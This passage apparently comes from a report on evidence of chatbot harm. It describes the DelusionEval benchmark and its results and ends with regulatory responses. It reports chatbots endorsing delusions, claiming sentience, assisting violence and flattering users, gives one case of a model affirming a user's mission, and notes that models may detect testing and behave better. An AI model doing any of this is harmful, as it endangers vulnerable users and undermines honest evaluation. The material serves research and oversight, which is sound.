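Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, built such a test from the logs of 18 people. They cut the logs into stretches of up to 20 messages and looked for clear examples of 16 of the chatbot behaviours coded in the earlier study. This produced 589 different conversation histories. Some were used for more than one behaviour, which brought the total to 677 histories with 12,591 messages.

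The test works through each history one user message at a time:

1. The model receives the original conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes a reply.
2. Another model, GPT-5.1, rates from 0 to 10 how well the reply fits the behaviour in question. A rating at or above a fixed cutoff counts as 1, and anything lower as 0.
3. The researchers discard the reply. For the user's next message, the model receives the original conversation again, including what the original chatbot wrote.

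A model's score for a behaviour is the share of its replies that show it:

score = (sum of the 1s and 0s over all histories) / (number of replies scored)

If a behaviour had 50 histories with ten user messages each, a model would write 500 replies, and one that showed the behaviour in 60 of them would score 12%. Every model gets the same messages, so differences in their scores can't come from differences between their users.

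The table gives scores on four behaviours for some of the models, with the original chatbots' replies for comparison.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Assisted violence | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 14.6% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 9.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 0.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 6.0% | 47.4% |
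| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 14.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 1.8% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o. It still scored 15.6% for delusional behaviour overall, mostly because 41.1% of its replies in the relevant histories had metaphysical themes such as souls or awakening, which a chatbot can discuss without endorsing a delusion. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, rarely did anything harmful but also rarely discouraged self-harm, so a company that tested only for bad behaviour would judge it too favourably.

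Newer and larger models were not reliably safer. OpenAI's models got worse on delusional behaviour, from 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo to 50.3% for the newer GPT-4o, before they improved. On romantic and similar relationship behaviour, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.6% and the larger Claude Opus 4.7 scored 27.0%.

Giving models more time to reason made little difference. One user planned to travel the world telling people about the chatbot's birth and urging them to honour their own AI's autonomy. The larger Qwen model's written reasoning included a reminder not to claim real sentience, but it treated the exchange as role-play, although most of these users were not role-playing. The model replied that the user's plan was the mission it was born for.

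The GPT-5.4 version in the test dates from March 2026, so the results may not apply to newer chatbots. Repeating the test would be cheap, since a single run, including judging, cost at most $228 for any of the models.

The flattery scores need the same caution as those in the earlier study, because a model that scored zero would be unpleasant to talk to. For example, when a user announced 30 days of sobriety, GPT-5.4 Nano congratulated them, and the judge gave the reply the maximum rating for positive affirmation, which counts towards sycophancy.

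### Why GPT-4o did better the second time

The chatbot replies in the selected histories scored 86.2% for delusional behaviour, and GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of them. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the same conversations again, its new replies scored only 50.3%.

Most of the gap probably comes from how Moore and colleagues chose the histories. For each behaviour, they started with the 10% of stretches where it was most frequent, relaxed that cutoff when they had too few, and kept the clearest examples. Chatbots don't give the same answer every time. Suppose GPT-4o endorses a delusion in half its replies at moments like these. In some stretches it will happen to do so nine times out of ten, and the researchers will keep those. If they run it again on the same stretches, it will go back to about five times out of ten, even though the model hasn't changed.

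The 86.2% therefore doesn't measure GPT-4o's usual behaviour, and it makes every other model look better by comparison. A model exactly as bad as GPT-4o would appear to have a rate of delusional replies 36 percentage points lower. The fair comparison is between GPT-4o's second attempt and GPT-5.4's 15.6%. That difference is still large, at about 35 percentage points (95% confidence interval 28 to 42).

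Selection may not explain the whole gap. The second attempt used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the 2025 updates that made the model more flattering. The test also lacked ChatGPT's memory and OpenAI's system prompt, which users had. If these differences mattered much, the test makes GPT-4o and perhaps other models look safer than their users would find them. Rerunning GPT-4o on stretches chosen at random would help show how much of the gap comes from selection.

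The test may also be too hard on newer models because each has to continue a conversation in which a different chatbot has already agreed that the user is a prophet. A newer model might never have let the conversation get that far. But models do have to take over conversations in real use. When OpenAI moves a sensitive conversation to another model, the new model gets everything the old one wrote.

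### Adding the earlier messages

The standard test gives a model at most 20 messages, but one conversation in the logs has 5,067. Moore and colleagues therefore repeated the test on GPT-5.4, adding earlier messages from the original conversation to each history. In the histories about self-harm, the share of replies that failed to discourage it rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the model also received the 350 preceding messages.

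The test scores a reply to every user message in a history, so these percentages don't mean that GPT-5.4 ignored a third of suicidal people. A chatbot that urged someone to get help and then spent three replies comforting them would fail on those three. The histories about self-harm also come from only six people. The higher figure includes only replies preceded by at least 350 messages, while the lower one includes all replies, so some of the rise could be due to the kinds of conversations that grow that long.

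A model may also behave worse in a long conversation because it has more bad replies to imitate. To test this, the researchers held constant the share of earlier chatbot messages that showed the behaviour. Each additional 100 messages still raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship behaviour by about 6, and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4. Flattery and assistance with harm did not clearly change.

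OpenAI had already admitted that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. The replay gives an independent estimate of that degradation in a model that does well on short extracts, which means a company that tested only short extracts would miss the problem.

### Tests with invented users

Before researchers had chat logs, they used invented users to test how chatbots respond to delusions. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) has 16 scripted conversations. A clinician wrote 12 user messages for each, moving from loneliness or curiosity to a delusion and then to a dangerous plan. An automated judge scored each model's replies from 0, for challenging the delusion, to 2, for confirming or elaborating on it.

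The eight models averaged 0.91, ranging from 0.26 for Claude Sonnet 4 (the best) to 1.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (the worst). Models suggested professional or other support in only about a third of the replies where it was called for, and never suggested it in 51 of the 128 conversations.

The scripts came in pairs. In one version the user stated the delusion and the harmful plan openly, and in the other the user hid them behind requests that sounded harmless. Models did significantly worse with the hidden version. Invented users have an advantage over real ones here, because a researcher can change one thing and keep the rest the same.

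Other tests vary how the invented user behaves. The independent researcher Samuel Paech released Spiral-Bench in 2025, in which a program plays the user and a judge looks for nine kinds of behaviour. According to Moore and colleagues, every model in it reinforced delusions. They also describe a test in which Luke Nicholls and colleagues (2026) gave models earlier parts of a single simulated conversation and coded 200 replies by hand. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) credits Nicholls and colleagues with showing that accumulated conversation makes models behave differently from one another, but criticises them for covering only five models and leaving out delusions about AI itself.

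Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from the posting histories of real Reddit users and had them hold long conversations with GPT, LLaMA and Qwen models. Each simulated user starts with a real person's concerns and way of writing, but the conversations can't show how that person would have answered a chatbot.

The real logs showed user behavior that the test designers had missed or could only guess at. In one, a user who feared losing the personality of "their" chatbot asked it for a ritual message that would preserve it, then pasted the message into a series of new conversations, refining it along the way. Another user invented a special greeting to check that the same chatbot was still there. Moore and colleagues found that users commonly feared the company would erase a chatbot they believed was conscious, and that this fear seemed to feed delusions about AI developers.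 A tester who always starts with an empty conversation would not see what happens when a user carries an old personality into a new one.

The logs also show that some of these conversations began with ordinary requests or projects. One user started by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with one of its characters. A 12-message script compresses a change that could take months.

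But the test with invented users produced a similar result. Both *The Psychogenic Machine* and DelusionEval tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in both, Gemini was somewhat more likely to go along with delusions. The scripts also drew partly on the experiences of affected people, because Au Yeung and colleagues based the themes on cases in the press. A company that had run those 16 scripts on GPT-4o would have found plenty to worry about without reading any private conversations, but it would have needed logs to find out how the model behaved after several hundred messages.

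All the evidence from real logs comes from a few people. The study of 19 logs, DelusionEval and Mehta and colleagues' analysis of who influenced whom all draw on the same collection, and many of its contributors also gave interviews. Because all three use the same conversations, their agreement should not count as independent confirmation. Moore and colleagues repeated their main comparisons 18 times, leaving out one person each time, and the direction of the differences never changed. This shows that no single person produced the differences, but it doesn't show that other users would be similar.

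### Consent and custody

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, so a log that helps researchers can also expose the person who shares it. SPIRALS, the Stanford-based project behind these studies, lets people who want to keep the details private report a harm by describing what happened, without handing over their conversations.

Consent is harder to establish when the log includes other people. A man who shares a year of conversations may also reveal his wife's illness and his colleagues' secrets without their consent. One of the 19 users died by suicide, so someone else must have decided to share that user's log. A family may have good reasons to share a log, but the person who wrote the messages might have refused.

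To protect participants, Moore and colleagues used software that replaces names, email addresses and phone numbers with invented ones. Eight team members then read the selected histories and removed what the software had missed. The replacements can be clumsy, as when one user's holiday became an "Angela Crane cruise". The researchers worry that a model could detect from such oddities that it is being tested, and might then behave better than usual.

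Some participants also gave their chat logs to journalists, so removing names is not enough to protect their identities. Anyone could compare an unusual theory or phrase in the data with a published article. Researchers who want the logs must therefore accept Stanford University's *DelusionEval Controlled Data Use Agreement* (2026). It forbids them to try to identify anyone, to combine the data with other information in a way that makes identification easier, or to pass the data on. They also may not use it for advertising, insurance or police profiling, or to build systems that reinforce delusions.

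The agreement also limits use to non-commercial scientific research. This is understandable, since people who believe a company harmed them may not want to help it develop its next product for free. But the limit could stop chatbot makers from using the test on a model before release, when it would do the most good. Stanford could solve this by running the test for companies and giving them only the scores, or by offering a separate licence that the contributors had agreed to.

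A support group could keep its own collection, so that evidence would not depend on one university. It would have to protect some of the most sensitive text its members have ever written, perhaps with volunteers and little money. If members sue, the company's lawyers may demand to see the collection. Leaving the logs with the chatbot company is no safer for users, because the company decides how long to keep them and may try to sell them with its other assets if it goes bankrupt.

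Privacy also limits what other scientists can check. Eight people could read 20-message extracts closely enough to remove identifying details, but not the hundreds of messages before each one. Moore and colleagues therefore do not release the longer conversations, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment in which GPT-5.4 was less likely to discourage self-harm when it had more of the conversation. Stanford could make this possible without releasing the text by running outside researchers' models on its own computers and sending them the results.

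## How institutions came to recognise harms, or refused to

Support groups can collect good accounts of harm, and researchers can build tests from members' chat logs, but users are no safer until someone with power over the product acts. Usually an institution must first recognise the harm, meaning it officially accepts that the harm exists and calls for action. Institutions get this decision wrong in both directions. Japan's government stopped recommending the HPV vaccine because of injuries that later studies did not find, and NICE told British doctors for years that antidepressant withdrawal was usually mild and short.

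Groups that win recognition tend to go through the same stages. Doctors, companies or officials dismiss the first complaints. The people affected find one another and document what happened to them. Someone with professional standing takes their side, and the group gets a hearing before a committee, a court or a parliament. Finally, an institution takes formal action, such as issuing a warning, a restriction or a new guideline. A group can go through every stage and still be wrong, because a hearing doesn't test whether a product caused an illness.

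### Essure

Essure was a permanent contraceptive made of two small metal coils. A doctor placed one in each fallopian tube, where its fibres caused inflammation and the resulting scar tissue blocked the tube. The FDA approved it in 2002 after trials without a control group. The main trial reported on 439 women, whom the manufacturer had followed for only a year. None became pregnant, but in 4.6% of participants a coil perforated a tube, came out or ended up in the wrong place. The FDA told Type Investigations (2017) that it had not needed a control group because doctors already knew the results of tubal ligation, the usual sterilisation operation.

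Angie Firmalino had bleeding, fatigue and stabbing pains after she received the Essure device. According to Refinery29 (2016), her doctors found years later that one coil had moved into her uterus and the other was embedded in its wall. In 2011 she started a Facebook group, Essure Problems, to warn friends and family. By 2015 it had more than 18,000 members, and members told WGBH (2015) that their doctors, the FDA and the manufacturer, Bayer, had dismissed their concerns for years.

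The group began asking the FDA for meetings in 2012. A first review in 2013 concluded that Essure was an effective alternative to surgery, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation. The women kept pressing and gained allies. Madris Tomes, a former FDA analyst, studied the agency's device reports, and three Yale physicians, including Joseph Ross, criticised the trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The FDA held a public hearing in September 2015. In 2016, 14 years after approving Essure, it required a boxed warning and ordered Bayer to compare the device with tubal ligation. William Maisel, the FDA's chief scientist for devices, said the agency was acting partly because "more rigorous research is needed".

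The number of complaints was a poor measure of the harm. BuzzFeed News' *These Women Just Met With The FDA Chief* reports that Tomes had counted more than 26,000 by early 2018, when about 10,600 people were suing Bayer. Lawsuits can prompt reports, and some complaints came from the litigation itself, where Bayer found them in social media material and had to pass them to the FDA. Careless use of these records also damaged the campaign. Congressman Mike Fitzpatrick used Tomes's analysis to claim that Essure was associated with 303 reports of fetal deaths, and his office had to clarify the claim a week later (Mezher, 2016, *Congressman, Consultant Discuss Goals in Raising Claims About Essure*).

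Recognising the women's complaints made it harder to find out whether they were right. The study that the FDA ordered was supposed to enrol 1,400 women who had Essure and 1,400 who had tubal ligation. But fewer women were choosing Essure, and in 2018 the FDA restricted its sale and Bayer announced that it would leave the American market. The study ended up with 340 women who had Essure and 788 who had tubal ligation, according to SouthGATV's *Essure birth control device tied to higher rates of pain and bleeding*.

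Interim results in 2020 showed that the Essure group had more chronic pelvic pain, abnormal bleeding and further gynaecological surgery, but similar pregnancy rates. Bayer replied that it was too early to draw conclusions and that several large studies had found the two methods about equally safe (Medical Xpress, 2020). The study did not randomly assign women to a method, and those with Essure had probably read about its reputation, which could affect their symptoms and their decisions about surgery.

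Other studies more clearly support some of the women's claims but not others. *Safety and efficacy of hysteroscopic sterilization compared with laparoscopic sterilization* (Jialin Mao and colleagues, 2015) found that 2.4% of New York patients who had the Essure procedure needed another operation within a year, compared with 0.2% after tubal ligation. Kim Bouillon and colleagues (2018) followed more than 105,000 French women for up to three years and also found more repeat operations after Essure, but no increase in autoimmune disease, which many members of the Facebook group blamed on the coils. The evidence on pain is mixed. Three studies in the review *Comparing options for females seeking permanent contraception in high resource countries* found no significant difference in adverse effects such as pain and bleeding, and in one of them chronic pelvic pain was less common with Essure-type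 procedures after two years.

Bayer agreed to pay $1.6 billion to settle American claims over its contraceptive device Essure. In December 2024 an Australian judge dismissed a class action by more than 1,400 women with much the same complaints. He found that pelvic pain and abnormal bleeding are common in women of reproductive age and that the evidence did not show the device had caused them, according to *Contraceptive class action against Bayer fails* (2025), a summary by the law firm Barry Nilsson. Neither the settlement nor the dismissal establishes whether Essure caused the harms the women reported. The women were right that Essure often led to more surgery. They have not shown that it caused autoimmune disease, and whether it caused their pain is still an open question.

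### Three British scandals in one review

In February 2018 the British government set up the Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review, led by Baroness Julia Cumberlege, to examine three products that patients had campaigned about for years or decades. The products were Primodos, a hormone pill that doctors used as a pregnancy test; sodium valproate, an epilepsy drug; and pelvic mesh, a plastic net that surgeons implant to treat incontinence and prolapse. The panel met more than 700 people. *First Do No Harm* (2020), the review's report, called the healthcare system "disjointed, siloed, unresponsive and defensive", and praised the patient groups as well informed and research-based.

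All three groups described the same struggle to make anyone listen, but the evidence for their claims differs greatly. Valproate causes birth defects. About 10% of babies exposed to it in the womb have physical defects such as spina bifida, and about 40% have developmental delay or autism. Doctors had a serious reason to keep prescribing it, because it controls epilepsy very well and uncontrolled seizures can kill a pregnant woman. But that doesn't explain why many women never heard about the risk. In 2018, more than 40 years after the drug reached Britain, regulators barred doctors from prescribing it to women who could become pregnant unless the women were in a pregnancy prevention programme.

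Mesh had clearly injured some women, some of whom came to meet the panel in wheelchairs. Surgeons also had evidence for mesh. A review of 81 trials by Abigail Ford and colleagues (2017) found that mesh slings cured most women's stress incontinence, at least in the short term. Nobody could weigh the cures against the injuries, because the health service did not know how many women had received mesh or how many later had complications. England suspended most uses of mesh for stress incontinence in July 2018, before the panel had finished its review.

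The Primodos claim is the least certain. In 1967 the paediatrician Isabel Gal and colleagues reported that 19 of 100 mothers of babies with spina bifida had taken a hormone pregnancy test, compared with 4 of 100 other mothers. The manufacturer withdrew Primodos in 1978. In 2017 a government expert group found insufficient evidence of a causal link, and in 2023 a judge dismissed claims by more than 170 people because they had no new evidence of causation. Cumberlege's panel saw only a "possible association", according to the Health and Social Care Committee's *Primodos* (2026), but concluded that the tests should have been off the market from 1967.

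The panel's conclusion is consistent with the expert group's. Primodos treated no illness, and a urine test could do the same job, so a modest suspicion was enough reason to stop using it. Stopping valproate required stronger evidence because some patients had no good alternative. Compensating families is a different problem because it normally assumes that the product caused the injury.

The UK government apologised to all three groups in 2020 and later appointed a Patient Safety Commissioner, as the review had recommended. In February 2024 the commissioner, Henrietta Hughes, called for compensation for people harmed by valproate and mesh. *Devolved governments call for action on valproate redress* (Bone, 2026) reports that health ministers in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have since pressed the UK government for an answer. After the government replied to Hughes on 2 December 2026,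 she said that thousands of people still had "no decision, no firm timetable and no clear route to redress" (Patient Safety Commissioner, 2026, *Government’s long-awaited response on redress a missed opportunity*).

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to "get justice for the Primodos victims" and backed compensation for them, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Burnham says he will work to 'get justice' for Primodos victims* (2026). A parliamentary committee plans to hear from campaigners, experts and a minister on 16 December. The Primodos families have the prime minister's pledge even though their claim about cause is the weakest of the three. Nobody seriously disputes the valproate families' claim, but they have no date for a decision.

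### Fluoroquinolones and the public hearing

Fluoroquinolones are strong antibiotics that doctors have used for both pneumonia and minor bladder infections, among other illnesses. Some patients reported torn tendons, nerve pain, exhaustion and confusion that lasted for months or years after a short course. The FDA had warned about tendon ruptures since 2008. For a hearing in 2015, its staff wrote a case definition for the broader set of symptoms. It covered previously healthy people who had taken the drug for a minor infection and then had problems in at least two body systems that lasted 30 days or more and left them disabled. The staff found 178 cases in reports going back to 1997, and in 2016 the FDA advised doctors to avoid these drugs for minor infections if patients had other options.

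The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held its second public hearing, on quinolones and fluoroquinolones, on 13 June 2018, after an earlier one on valproate. The agenda, EMA's *Public Hearing* (2018), gave each speaker five minutes and listed a patient support group alongside individual patients. Pink Sheet's *EU Patients Decry Medical ‘Ignorance’ About Side-Effects Of Quinolones & Fluoroquinolones* reported that speakers described battling doctors' "ignorance" of the side effects.

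Less than four months later, the EMA's safety committee recommended taking some of the older drugs off the market and restricting the rest. NovaMedica's *EMA recommends to restrict the use of fluoroquinolone and quinolone antibiotics* (2018) says the committee's review incorporated views from the hearing. But the hearing can't have prompted the review, which began in early 2017, before any patient spoke. Patients probably had more influence on how seriously the committee took the duration of the harm, which a report form records badly. *Public Hearings; experience so far*, the European Medicines Agency's slides about its first two hearings, concludes that they led to better safety recommendations but took a lot of resources.

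Defenders of the drugs point out that they save lives in serious infections and that lasting disability is very rare. The EMA agreed with both points and kept the drugs for patients who need them. The link with tendon damage is well established, but researchers understand much less about the combination of nerve, muscle and mental symptoms that some patients describe, and no test can confirm it. The restrictions had a limited effect. A study of six European countries found that many doctors were still prescribing the drugs outside the recommended uses, and in 2023 the EMA reminded doctors of the restrictions.

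### The PACE trial

Patients with myalgic encephalomyelitis, also called chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), challenged a treatment by checking the calculations behind it. The PACE trial, which Peter White and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2011, assigned 641 British patients to specialist medical care alone or to the same care with one of three therapies. Two of these were graded exercise therapy, in which patients steadily increase their activity, and cognitive behavioural therapy, which aimed to change beliefs and habits that the researchers thought were prolonging the illness. White and colleagues reported in 2013 that 22% of patients in each of these two groups recovered, compared with 7% of those who received medical care alone.

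Patients noticed that the trial's definition of recovery had changed. The trial scored physical function from 0 to 100 and admitted only people who scored 65 or less. The original plan required at least 85 for recovery, but the published analysis required only 60. Someone could therefore join at 65, decline to 60, and still meet that part of the definition.

Alem Matthees, an Australian patient, requested the anonymised data from Queen Mary University of London in 2014. The university refused, citing patients' privacy and the risk of harassment by activists, and spent more than £200,000 on the legal case. In August 2016, a tribunal ordered it to release the data. Carolyn Wilshire, a psychologist, then worked with Matthees and two other patients on *Can patients with chronic fatigue syndrome really recover after graded exercise or cognitive behavioural therapy?* (2017). Under the original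 definition of recovery, 7% of patients recovered with CBT, 4% with graded exercise and 3% with medical care alone. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The trial's researchers replied that they had changed the definition before seeing the results, because the first version was too strict. They also stressed that, on other measures, patients had improved more with the two therapies. Even by the original plan's test of improvement, about 20% of patients improved with either therapy, compared with about 10% without. But patients knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own fatigue and function, which could explain a modest difference.

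Whether graded exercise causes harm is a separate dispute. In a 2019 survey for British patient charities, about two-thirds of respondents who had tried it said their physical health got worse. The survey recruited through patient groups, so respondents were self-selected. In the PACE trial, only 1% to 2% of patients in any group had a serious adverse reaction, and graded exercise was no worse than the other treatments. Both results could be right if therapists outside the trial pushed patients harder than its manual allowed.

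NICE had recommended both therapies since 2007. The committee that wrote its new guideline, which included patients and carers, rated the evidence for them as low or very low in quality. NICE postponed publication in August 2021 after medical royal colleges objected, then issued the guideline that October. Under it, doctors should not offer exercise programmes with fixed increases, and should offer CBT only to help people cope. White and 50 other researchers and clinicians (2023) accused NICE of eight errors, including marking down trials that had not required patients to have post-exertional malaise, but NICE stood by its guideline.

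In their reanalysis, Matthees and his colleagues showed that a published recovery rate depended on a late change in definition. Anyone with the data could repeat their calculation, so the finding did not require anyone to believe a patient's account. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the calculations behind its estimates of how many users are in crisis.

### What chatbot companies changed

OpenAI acknowledged a problem much sooner than the FDA did with Essure. On 4 August 2025 it wrote that GPT-4o had at times "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The first puzzling emails had reached Sam Altman less than five months earlier. The statement followed weeks of press coverage but came before the Raine family's lawsuit.

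The lawsuit seems to have affected protections for teenagers. The Raines sued on 26 August. OpenAI published its admission about long conversations that day, announced parental controls within a week and launched them a month later. It may already have been working on the controls, but the timing makes the lawsuit a likely reason they came so quickly.

In October OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests. It had consulted more than 170 clinicians and searched its users' conversations, but families and journalists had been describing the same problems since spring. OpenAI has not published a record showing how much each source contributed to the decision.

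OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026 is weak evidence that the company accepted claims that the model had harmed users. Lawyers had blamed the model for deaths and delusions, and lawsuits may have influenced the decision. But OpenAI said it retired the model because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which would be about 800,000 people out of 800 million. Thousands of users protested against losing it.

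Character.AI gave its reasons more openly. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November, and would be limited to two hours a day until then. It cited news reports and questions from regulators about how such conversations affect teenagers. Many of those reports originated with Megan Garcia, who had sued the company a year earlier over her son's death. Parents' accounts, journalism and litigation therefore all contributed to the decision.

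Such changes last only while the company wants to keep them and stays in business. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, warns that the company's technology will probably survive under licence. It also points out that teenagers can move to chatbots with fewer safeguards.

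### What courts and governments did

The first important ruling came in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death. The seven lawsuits that families and users filed against OpenAI in November 2025 could end in settlements too. Even so, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages and test results that no support group could obtain.

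In September 2025, Garcia and Matthew Raine testified as parents before a Senate subcommittee. In October, two senators proposed to ban AI companions for minors. In November, a House subcommittee heard from psychiatrists and a privacy researcher. The Federal Trade Commission had meanwhile ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test for harm to children and monitor it after release.

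California acted faster. Governor Gavin Newsom signed its companion chatbot law on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Companies must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and take steps to keep sexually explicit material from them. People harmed by a violation can sue. Garcia campaigned for the law. A senator introduced the bill in January 2025, before the Human Line Project existed, so the group could not have inspired it.

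Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the same day. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or pose certain other dangers. He argued that such a broad rule could amount to a total ban for minors. The objection has some force, since no company can guarantee what a language model will write, but a weaker rule leaves companies to decide how much risk to children is acceptable.

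In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They drew on deaths and breakdowns described in the press and in lawsuits, and asked for independent audits, a public procedure for handling such incidents, and direct warnings to users who had received dangerous replies. In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI, accusing it of endangering children. It was the first state to sue a chatbot company over such harms.

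Most of this activity concerns children and suicide. Allan Brooks was an adult who survived, so California's law would have done little to help him. Lawmakers had good reasons to start with children, who need more protection. But the delusional spirals that support groups carefully documented have led mainly to letters, lawsuits and voluntary changes.

The groups now have more professional allies. The American Psychological Association reports that psychologists are pushing for safeguards. On 19 and 20 October 2026, psychologists and civil society leaders met at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill to set a shared agenda for research and policy, according to the AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026). Lawyers, parents and advocacy groups also attended, as Chatterjee (2026) reports in *New org weighs AI's impact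 on mental health*. This may be a more useful forum for the parents than a Senate hearing, because the researchers there can design studies to test the parents' claims.

### Duties to report chatbot harm

A drug company has to pass on reports of serious reactions even if it doubts that its product caused them, but chatbot companies have much narrower duties.

| Rule | What companies must report | What it leaves out |
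|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Deaths and serious injuries, if the chatbot is a regulated medical device | All-purpose chatbots |
| California's companion chatbot law | From July 2027, a yearly count of referrals to crisis services, and the procedures for suicidal users | Delusions, and what happened to the user after the referral |
| California's law on the most advanced AI models | "Critical safety incidents", such as loss of control of a model that causes injury, usually within 15 days | Most breakdowns and suicides of chatbot users |
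| European Union's AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, including deaths and serious harm to health | Less capable models, and harms the company has not connected to its model |

California's yearly count of crisis-line referrals could easily mislead. A company whose chatbot refers every sad user to a crisis line will report a higher number than one whose chatbot ignores suicidal users. The law also does not require companies to report a denominator, such as the total number of users.

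The European duty comes closest to drug reporting. A code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed explains how companies can comply. The code covers serious harm to mental health and gives a company 15 days to make its first report, or 10 if someone has died. Both periods start when the company knows, or has reason to suspect, that its model was involved. Whether it does depends on complaints reaching someone who can recognise them, which did not happen with Brooks's three messages to OpenAI.

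None of these rules creates a chatbot equivalent of the Yellow Card scheme. An American family can complain to the Federal Trade Commission, but its form was designed for consumer complaints and has no fields for which model the person used, when they stopped sleeping or whether anyone saved the chat log.
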